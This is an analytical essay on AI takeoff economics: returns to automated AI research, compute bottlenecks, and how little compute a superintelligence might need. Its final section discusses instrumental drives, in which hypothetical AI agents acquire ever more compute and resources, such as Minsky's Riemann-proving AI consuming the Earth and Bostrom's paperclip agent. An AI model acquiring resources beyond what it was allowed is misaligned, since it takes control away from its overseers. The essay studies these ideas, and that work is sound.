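E is the research effort at a given moment, θ is a constant, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress. The returns to research are λ ÷ β.

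The simpler version above sets λ to 1, which ignores this loss. If λ is lower and r stays the same, the threshold is still r = 1, but doubling times change more slowly. For example, when r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last if λ = 0.5, compared with 0.89 times if λ = 1.

The model also sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, as Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. With infinitely many researchers, it would predict infinite progress in five minutes, but real experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. It includes the number of AI researchers but doesn't allow for their becoming smarter, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a much smarter one is worth.

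The assumption that AI can do all the research also matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops this assumption and models better AI technology as both increasing the AI research that each unit of compute supplies and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one can't easily make up for a lack of another. Getting more AI research from each unit of compute therefore can't sustain a speed-up for long if people still have to do some of the work.

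Finally, A is a single number, although AI may improve some parts of the software much more than others. If two processes each use half of a system's compute and AI can improve only one of them, efficiency can at most double, which would produce a short spurt of growth.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) does this for five kinds of software.

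| Software | Best estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

(The ranges are 90% intervals. SAT solvers are programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true.)

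The chess estimate has by far the best data. Stockfish is an open project, and its developers record how much each version improves its play. Erdil and colleagues converted 255 of these measurements into savings in computing time, and measured research by the number of tests the project ran each day. They then estimated the values of β and λ that best fit the changes in both series.

For the other four, they had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured the amount of research by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. For each, they started with a very wide range of possible values for r and narrowed it using that one data point. The figure for SAT solvers is especially rough because it rests on a statement in another paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. They took this to mean a doubling every two years.

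A cruder method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research. For Stockfish, this gives 2.4, which is nearly three times the careful estimate and above the threshold instead of below it. Most estimates for language models still rely on a similar method.

The research input in the chess figure is tests, which need computing power, rather than the number of people thinking about chess programs. The figure therefore applies to automated AI research only if a fixed stock of chips can run more and more tests.

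Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways. When they measured research by the number of published papers, their estimate of r and its entire 90% interval were above 1. But counting papers leaves out much of the work inside companies and ideas from other fields, such as the computer vision techniques used in language models.

They then used data on OpenAI, whose compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and whose staff had grown about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models in general had grown about 3-fold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, these figures give an r of about 0.96. This estimate is probably too low, because it counts progress that academics helped to make as the work of OpenAI's researchers alone.

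Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, adjusted historical estimates of r by judgement to reach a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The outcome is extremely sensitive to r within this range. If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold gain takes about 15 months at r = 3.6 and about 9,000 years at r = 0.4.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

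AI already does part of the work, so it's possible to ask how strong the loop is now. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough calculation in September. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale, and multiplied three numbers:

- the return to research, which they put at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both grown about threefold a year
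- the effect of software efficiency on AI ability, which they put at 6.5
- the effect of AI ability on research effort, which nobody has measured directly

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. The last number therefore has to be at least 0.15, meaning that an extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to speed up research by about 15%.

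To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the productivity benefit was close to zero. This implies a productivity gain of 9% per point, and the product of the three numbers is about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

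This is reasonable evidence that the loop had not been sustaining itself on average since early 2025, but the result depends heavily on the threefold figure for software efficiency. If efficiency instead grew 10-fold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and research inputs grew at the same rate as before, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the product about 1.2. But research inputs have probably grown faster since coding agents arrived. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The benefit from each extra point seems to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the loop's current strength.

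The finding is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. AI can make research much faster even while the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, just as a nuclear reactor slightly short of a self-sustaining chain reaction (k slightly below 1) still multiplies the neutrons supplied to it.

### The compute bottleneck

The main objection to this model is that AI research needs experiments as well as researchers. People usually can't tell in advance whether a new training method will work, so they have to try it, and that takes compute. A million AI researchers could waste less compute by choosing their experiments more carefully, but after that they would need more chips to go faster. And as ideas get harder to find, each improvement would take more experiments, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow.

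Tom Davidson puts the objection into numbers in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a formula that economists apply to labour and machinery, the constant-elasticity production function:

speed of research = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute for experiments and L is the labour of AI researchers, both measured as multiples of today's amounts. When K and L are both 1, the speed is 1. The weight α is the importance of compute at the start, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, compute and labour are complements.

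Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the speed approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 1/2), this ceiling is 2^5, or 32 times today's speed, at ρ = −0.2, and 2^2.5, or about 5.7 times, at ρ = −0.4. In the special case of ρ = 0, the equal-weight formula becomes the square root of K × L, which has no ceiling.

| AI labour, relative to today | Speed at ρ = 0 | Speed at ρ = −0.2 | Speed at ρ = −0.4 |
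|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing that Epoch AI's researchers used when they raised the objection. They concluded that a feedback loop with inputs this complementary would die out before software became ten times as efficient. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

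A ceiling on speed also means progress eventually slows, even if r is above 1. Near the ceiling, the amount of effective research per year is almost constant. Each doubling still takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, so at r = 1.2 each doubling takes nearly 1.8 times as long as the one before.

Even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, a lack of additional compute can keep the loop from speeding up. Doubling AI labour then less than doubles research effort, because compute hasn't grown with it. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort and labour for one-third. The relevant return is then only a third of r, so r would have to be above 3 for the loop to speed up. Of the best estimates above, only the one for SAT solvers is that high.

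### Why the bottleneck might be weaker in AI research

Davidson thinks studies of factories are a poor guide to AI. Labour per machine in these studies typically varies by about a factor of two, while the argument about AI applies the same formula to factors of thousands or millions. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times.

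Bottlenecks also look weaker over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to invent ways of working that suit their new mix of labour and machinery. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, rather than the years people would take.

Davidson also finds the ceilings hard to believe, because a laboratory with unlimited superintelligent researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and tune all of its software. He considers a ceiling below 10 times today's speed implausible and has doubts about one below 30. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

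That argument depends on the equal weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill's figure suggests, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 is about 7.6, not 32. With that weight, a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12. Davidson used his own judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, to decide which ceilings are plausible. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low one.

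His most important reply, in my reading of the debate's structure, concerns what the fixed input is.

Research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs in the formula, K and L, then double together, which doubles the speed of research whatever the value of ρ. The threshold therefore returns to r = 1, and the bottleneck disappears.

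Critics can answer that the experiments also have to grow. If researchers can validate a new method only in a run nearly as large as the largest ones, the ratio of research compute to the compute of a frontier training run is what matters. Better software makes both more effective, so the ratio stays the same.

Davidson points out, as he did to Josephson, that software progress hasn't slowed even though training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute and experiments near the frontier have become scarcer. Josephson replied that laboratories' smaller experiments have kept getting bigger. But his reply is stronger when the stock of chips is fixed, because those experiments would then stop growing.

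Some routes to better AI, such as building better tools around a finished model or having AI produce its own training data, might also avoid large experiments. Davidson argues that only one route needs to work, so the objection holds only if compute limits all of them.

### Evidence from AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and compute as prices changed, using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024.

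They estimated the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which measures how far a company shifts towards compute when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. Compute and labour are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The estimate for manufacturing is 0.7.

In the baseline version, the inputs are labour and raw compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so AI labour could easily replace compute.

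In the other version, the inputs are labour and near-frontier experiments. The experiments became more expensive relative to wages because frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies still spent a larger share on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

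Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of frontier training runs shouldn't change the answer, and doing so changes the answer completely.

The low estimate has a serious weakness, though. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The calculation also holds training compute constant, which means research compute can't vary either. The estimate therefore depends only on how the number of employees changed with prices, and contains no separate information about experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time.

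The evidence from AI companies doesn't settle much. Ho and Whitfill propose measuring the bottleneck directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Davidson defines a software explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He puts the chance of one happening despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. A wide range seems right, given how little anyone has measured.

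### What the search for efficiency costs in chips

If AI labour can replace experiments, a laboratory could make its software far more efficient on the chips it already has. If it can't, abundant AI labour gives the laboratory a strong reason to buy more chips for experiments, because extra chips become more valuable. Under the formula with equal weights and ρ = −0.2, doubling the compute for experiments today would speed up research by about 40%. With a thousand times as much AI labour, it would do so by about 73%, while doubling the labour again would add only 14%.

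Experiments already use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model, and 10% went to final training runs. If that split still held in 2025, when about half of the company's compute went to research and training, experiments and other such training took roughly 45% of the total. AI systems doing the research also need chips to run on.

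Ho and Whitfill's figures can also be used to estimate roughly how much compute it would take to keep efficiency growing threefold a year. With an r of 0.96, research effort has to grow about 3.2-fold a year. Suppose that AI does all the research labour, that labour accounts for a third of research effort, and that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need. The threefold gain in efficiency then raises research effort only about 1.4-fold, so compute has to grow about 2.2-fold a year to supply the rest. If performance per chip grows 1.6-fold a year, the laboratory needs about 1.4 times as many research chips each year to maintain that pace.

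## How little compute a superintelligence could run on

Better software can reduce the compute used for a task, but only down to the minimum number of operations the task requires. Nobody knows that minimum for human or superhuman intelligence. Researchers usually start their estimates from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

### The brain as a reference point

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many floating-point operations (FLOP) per second would be enough to do what a brain does. The method he trusts most starts from spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send each other across junctions called synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate what the brain does with each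 spike that crosses a synapse. Multiplying the three ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that the job requires more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. He also warns that the science is far from settled.

An H100 can in theory do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, which is twice Carlsmith's central figure. But a computer also needs the right software, enough memory and a fast connection between memory and processor. A leading AI chip of 2022 could do about a thousand operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from its main memory, whereas a synapse stores information and computes with it in the same place.

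At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain would use about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years of learning, which would take one H100 about 16 years at its rated speed. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 500 times as much compute to train Grok 4. But language models take in far more text than people do. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Jacob Cannell estimates that people think at about ten tokens a second, or 10 billion in a lifetime, and guesses that GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand times as many.

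None of these figures is a minimum. A program with fewer than 50 million weights can play chess far better than any person, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has used this comparison to suggest that a brain designed for science might beat people at it even if it were no bigger than a crow's. Human brains have changed very little since science began, so evolution has had almost no chance to make them good at it.

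### The limit on hardware

Physics does set a minimum for the energy that conventional computing uses. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a bit turns two possible states of a memory cell into one, and the lost distinction has to end up in the random motion of the surrounding atoms. Ordinary arithmetic erases bits all the time. If a chip adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8, nobody can tell afterwards whether it started with 3 and 5 or with 2 and 6.

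Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this to estimate a limit on the energy efficiency of AI chips. An operation at 8-bit precision takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least 8 bits, or perhaps 10 including intermediate steps. One joule can erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits, which is enough for about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Chips in 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit. At the limit, a machine could do Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second on about 30 millionths of a watt.

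A reversible computer could in principle use even less energy. It would keep enough information to run every step backwards, for example by outputting the 5 along with the 8, so it would never have to erase anything. Landauer's limit wouldn't apply to those steps. Cannell doesn't expect such machines to be practical in the near future.

All of this concerns the energy each operation takes, but the number of operations a mind needs depends on the algorithm. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives the example of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, or it can simulate a pocket calculator transistor by transistor and have the simulated calculator multiply them, which takes orders of magnitude more operations. If copying the brain's neurons is like simulating the calculator, Carlsmith's figures could be far too high, and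 we couldn't work out by how much from the laws of physics.

### How much room is left in software

Forethought estimates that better software could make AI training about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching its effective limits.

About 5 of the 12 orders of magnitude would come from making AI learn as efficiently as humans. Forethought supposes that training the first AI as good as top human experts takes 10²⁹ FLOP, while a person learns with 10²⁴. The larger number is an assumption about the training compute of a model called GPT-6, extrapolated from the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4. It is 200 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If a training run the size of Grok 4's were enough, the gap would shrink from 5 orders of magnitude to about 2.7.

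The other 7 orders of magnitude would come from learning more efficiently than people do. Forethought takes this number from Davidson and Houlden, whose range is 4 to 10. People spend little of their lives on focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and they have to share what they know through speech and writing. Brains also have to grow, fit inside a skull and run on food, and some people learn much faster than others whose brains have nearly the same design. These are good reasons to think the brain isn't optimal, but they don't help much in estimating whether the room for improvement is a factor of ten thousand or ten billion.

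Twelve orders of magnitude below 10²⁹ is 10¹⁷ FLOP, which an H100 could do in 50 seconds. At the ends of Forethought's range, 9 and 15 orders of magnitude, the same chip would take 14 hours or a twentieth of a second to train a top expert from scratch. Training takes roughly 6 operations per weight per token, so using 10¹⁷ FLOP to train on a lifetime's 10 billion tokens would leave room for fewer than 2 million weights. An AI trained with so little compute would have to learn from a tiny fraction of what a person takes in, or by some method very unlike today's.

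Forethought mainly uses the figure to ask how capable AI could become on the same chips, a use that may be easier to defend. The MIT experiments with older and newer designs suggest that some savings appear only in large training runs, so even if the largest systems could become much more efficient, the compute needed for a human-level system might not fall by the same factor. Software progress also might not reach the limit. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, rapid progress slows after about 3 orders of magnitude.

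### A brain in a box

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes guesses that an AI with human abilities and human speed will need about one gaming graphics card, even for training.

Byrnes points out that the design of the brain has to fit into a rather small genome, and that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet with this one design, people invented farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core which nobody has found yet. He thinks language models lack this core and their developers compensate with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. He expects training with the right algorithm to take a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022.

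In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes narrows Carlsmith's count of spikes through synapses in the human brain to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ per second, and thinks one operation per spike is plenty. That gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. He thinks there is a 75% chance that one such card could run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann after a few years of work on efficiency.

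Memory is the weaker part of the argument. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which an RTX 4090 could read through 100 times a second. He later raised this to 100 gigabytes, partly because of Kim Peek, a man who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit, but Byrnes kept his conclusion. He also admits that he may be wrong to disregard the number of synapses, in which case the system might need 10 to 100 terabytes. Just storing that much would take about 125 to 1,250 H100s.

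One reply to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepts the count of 10¹⁴ operations but objects that the brain's operations are highly sparse and that graphics chips run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way. If so, hardware that performs as many operations as the brain might still not be able to do the same work.

Yudkowsky once suggested a much lower requirement than Byrnes does, saying that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes found no written argument for this and doubts it, because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to hold the knowledge such a mind would need.

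The algorithm Byrnes has in mind is still a conjecture, and researchers have not found it in decades of studying the brain. He answered this objection in 2025 by comparing the algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, which remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that an important idea can stay hidden for a long time even if it turns out to be simple. He also expects language models to remain research tools, like a search engine, and not to discover the algorithm by themselves. If he is wrong about that, AI systems running on today's large clusters might discover an algorithm that makes most of that hardware unnecessary.

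### A million-fold waste

In *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, Andrew Trask reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a comparison with the brain. He argues that language models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generation wasted nearly all of their compute, and that laboratories tolerated this because they cared more about finishing first than about saving money.

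The largest source of waste Trask identifies is that GPT-3 used all its weights for every token. He compares this to a librarian who reads every book in the building before saying each word of an answer. Newer models, such as DeepSeek's, use only a section of the library at a time, and he thinks they could learn to use a single book or page. From the sizes of real libraries, he guesses that this would reduce compute by a further factor of 4,000 to 39 million. Smaller models that don't have to rediscover how knowledge is organised would reduce it by another factor of 10 to 40. He takes retraining models from scratch to be five-sevenths of the spending, so stopping it would reduce the total by a factor of 3.5. Multiplying all three gives a reduction of 140,000-fold to 5.46 billion-fold.

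The upper figure, 39 million, can't be right for anything like a present-day model. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, and dividing that by 39 million leaves about 800. The lower figure would leave 8 million, which is at least conceivable for easy tokens. Multiplying the savings may also count some of them twice, because using fewer weights at a time and having fewer weights in total partly remove the same waste. And a library is organised so that a person can find one book, while a hard question in science may draw on many subjects at once. Trask acknowledges that his estimates are crude and that the answer depends on how separable the world's knowledge is.

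His argument shows that a large saving in compute is possible without a new theory of intelligence, but it supports "possibly thousands" much better than "about a million".

### Whether the brain is already near the limit

Cannell thinks there is much less room to improve on the brain's efficiency. Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell replies that a synapse does something closer to a multiplication than to flipping a switch, and that a multiplication takes orders of magnitude more energy than erasing one bit. He also says Yudkowsky neglects the energy needed to carry signals along the brain's wiring. Given both, he considers the brain close to the efficiency limit of conventional, irreversible hardware. He adds that chipmakers are running into the limits of miniaturisation while chips are still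 less energy-efficient than the brain.

He also doubts that better software would greatly reduce the compute needed. He thinks that the basic recipe for intelligence is fairly easy to find, that evolution found it more than once, and that a system's abilities depend mostly on the compute used to train it. He predicted that human-level AI would take about as much training compute as GPT-4, and superintelligence far more. If he is right, a superintelligence couldn't rewrite itself to fit on a few chips, because there would be little waste to remove.

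The claim about energy met strong resistance. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) disputed it within the month. The physicist Jess Riedel had already called it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). He noted that biological systems sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Byrnes adds that a nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length to move a signal, even though moving the signal involves no irreversible computation.

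Cannell and Riedel disagree partly about which limit matters. Cannell compares the brain with machines that also have to send signals down wires, and Riedel compares it with the theoretical minimum, so both could be right. It is also unclear whether chips are still less energy-efficient than the brain. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, about five times Forethought's figure for chips in 2025. With Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, chips are already twice as efficient as the brain.

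Several readers objected that even if nobody can beat the brain's efficiency, a company can build an artificial brain the size of a factory and pay for the electricity. Cannell accepts that energy won't be a tight constraint on early human-level AI. So if he is right about efficiency, superintelligence is still possible, but it would need a great many chips.

### Running a mind and finding one

Carlsmith's figures are for the compute needed to run a mind once somebody has the software. Training takes much more, and how much more varies enormously. Byrnes observes that raising a person to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate by the researcher Holden Karnofsky that the ratio of training to a year of running might be several hundred million.

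Suppose a superintelligence could run on one H100 but took as much compute to train as Grok 4, about 8,000 years on that chip. To train it in three months, its developer would need 32,000 H100s running at full speed. If final training runs use only a tenth of research compute, as one estimate suggests OpenAI's did in 2024, the whole project, including experiments, would take ten times as much compute as the final run. The developer would have to buy or rent all of those chips before it had the superintelligence.

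Those chips would still be there afterwards. The 32,000 that had trained the system could run 32,000 copies of it.

### One mind per chip

The minimum compute for one human-level mind doesn't determine how many chips the world uses, because a million chips could run a million minds if each needed only one chip. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Based on their rated speed and ignoring memory limits, the number of minds these chips could run varies widely with the estimate of how much compute one mind needs.

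| FLOP per second for one mind | H100s per mind | Minds on 20 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 1/200 | 4 billion |
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes's upper bound) | 1/20 | 400 million |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) | 1/2 | 40 million |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's range) | 50 | 400,000 |
| 10²¹ (less than 10% likely to be too little) | 500,000 | 40 |

A superintelligence might also be many minds, or one much larger than a person's. Byrnes, who expects it to need the least compute, pictures a million enlarged and sped-up copies of von Neumann in constant communication. At one graphics card per copy, that would take a million cards, not counting what the extra size and speed would require. If software became a thousand times more efficient, the million copies could run on a thousand cards, or the million cards could run a billion copies.

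## What an AI agent would do with the compute it saves

Better software reduces the minimum compute a superintelligence needs to do what it already does. The superintelligence could then give up the chips it no longer needs or use them to run more copies of itself. The amount of compute it would choose to have could therefore rise or fall, depending on its goals and the cost of compute.

### Why an agent would seek both efficiency and compute

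AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have certain "drives" even if their goals look harmless. He uses the word to mean tendencies that a system will act on unless something in its design opposes them. His standard example, set out at length in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. Finding a more efficient way to search through moves would help the robot, because it would do the work once and benefit in every later game. More computing power would also help, and so would money for chess books and tutors.

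The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea further in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that some things are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals would pursue them as means. His list includes better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, not because they have a drive to do so.

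Bostrom also rejects the idea that a superintelligence without competitors might stop at a modest level of resources, such as the compute needed to run its mind and some virtual reality. It could use more compute to think faster or for longer, or to create more minds, and other resources for backups and defences. Even if it cared only about one small region of space, it could build computers elsewhere to work out how best to arrange that region.

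The two aims also support each other. Software that is 1% more efficient cuts an agent's spending on compute by about 1%, so efficiency is worth most to the agents that spend the most. But an agent could still want either more or fewer chips after a given improvement.

### A model of the choice

Suppose an agent uses an amount of compute c, and its software efficiency is E. The work it gets done is E × c. Let V be the value of that work to the agent, and let p be the cost of one unit of compute, measured in the same terms. The agent picks c to make

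V(E × c) − p × c

as large as possible. It adds compute until one more unit would be worth no more than it costs. (This resembles what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle, by which a rational system moves resources between its parts until an extra unit would do equal good in each of them.)

Better software has two opposing effects on the point at which an agent stops adding compute. Each unit of compute does more work, which makes it more valuable. But the agent also gets more done with the compute it already has, so further work may be worth less to it.

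Take an agent whose goal is to prove as many new theorems as possible. It never runs out of theorems, but they get harder. Its V might be a power function, V(w) = w^a, where w is the work done and a is between 0 and 1. One more unit of compute is then worth a × E^a × c^(a−1), and setting this equal to p gives

c = (a × E^a ÷ p)^(1/(1−a))

At a fixed price of compute, the amount an AI agent chooses to use grows as E^(a/(1−a)), where E is the efficiency of its software and the value of its work is proportional to the amount of work raised to the power a. If a is 1/2, four times the work is worth twice as much, and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the compute the agent wants.

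If a chess robot cares only about its rating, and every doubling of its search adds the same number of points, its V is a logarithm. Since log(E × c) = log E + log c, better software adds log E to V regardless of c. The robot therefore gains rating points but uses the same amount of compute as before.

An agent whose only goal is to translate one particular library has a fixed amount of work to do. If its software becomes ten times as efficient, it needs a tenth as much compute.

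An agent can also have goals that it approaches but never reaches. For example, if it estimates a number by running random simulations, its average squared error halves each time it doubles the number of simulations. If it minimises that error plus the cost of compute, the amount of compute it uses falls in proportion to 1/√E as its compute efficiency, E, rises.

| Value of extra work | How chosen compute changes with E | Compute after a tenfold efficiency gain |
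|---|---|---|
| Power function, a = 3/4 | E³ | 1,000 times as much |
| Power function, a = 1/2 | E | 10 times as much |
| Power function, a = 1/4 | E^(1/3) | 2.2 times as much |
| Logarithm | no change | the same |
| Error shrinks as 1 ÷ work | 1 ÷ √E | about a third |
| Fixed amount of work | 1 ÷ E | a tenth |

This assumes that the price of compute stays the same. An agent that tried to buy a thousand times as many chips would push the price up and end up with fewer than that. Cheaper chips have a different effect from better software. The chess robot would buy ten times as much compute if chips became ten times cheaper, while the translator wouldn't buy more at any price.

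Bostrom's example of an agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi is more extreme. Suppose every digit is worth the same to the agent and takes the same amount of work. The agent buys no compute while a digit costs more to calculate than it is worth. Once better software brings the cost below that value, the agent buys as much compute as it can get.

People who buy AI work follow the same rule, with money in place of the agent's goals.

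### Goals that can be finished

The translator seems like an agent that would reduce the demand for chips, but a goal that sounds limited may not stay limited in practice. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts a speculation by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Finding one proof is a limited goal, but an agent can't know beforehand how much work the proof will take, and more compute improves its chances.

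An agent can also keep checking a finished job. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could test whether they meet the specification, test again in case it made a mistake, and keep acquiring resources for more tests. Each round achieves less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if it has nothing better to do and loses nothing by acquiring the resources.

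The last condition matters because even a tiny price on compute can make an agent that would otherwise test endlessly use less compute as its software becomes more efficient. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something is wrong with the paperclips, each round of tests cuts that chance tenfold, and a round costs a billionth of what success is worth. The agent then stops after eight rounds. If its software becomes ten times as efficient, a ninth round becomes worthwhile, but nine rounds now use as much compute as 0.9 of an old round, so total compute falls by 89%.

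An agent in a hurry would want more chips at once, though not necessarily more computing in total. If a job divides neatly among chips, renting a thousand chips for an hour costs the same as renting one chip for a thousand hours, so the agent would rent the thousand. Better software would still reduce the number of chip-hours the job needs.

### Copies, rivals and the cost of chips

An open-ended goal leads to open-ended demand for compute only if extra copies or longer thought help achieve it. An agent running slow laboratory experiments may have to wait for results no matter how many copies of it are thinking. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. He compares this to the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

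Rivals can keep demand high even when software improves. Suppose two agents compete for a prize worth R, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total work that the two of them do. If they have the same software, each does best by using

c = R ÷ (4 × p)

Efficiency doesn't appear in this formula because an improvement that both agents have doesn't change either one's share. For a prize worth $1 billion, each spends $250 million on compute, however good the software gets. But if only one agent's software becomes ten times as efficient, the contest is so uneven that both cut their compute by about two-thirds. A lead in efficiency might therefore lower the demand for chips, but only until rivals copy it.

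Bostrom cautions that competing agents may already have taken the available resources and that strategy among several superintelligences is poorly understood.

The cost of compute also depends on whether the agent already controls the chips. If it does, it pays only for electricity and upkeep, so it might keep them all busy on work that wouldn't justify buying a new one. It could therefore keep using a lot of compute while buying no new chips.

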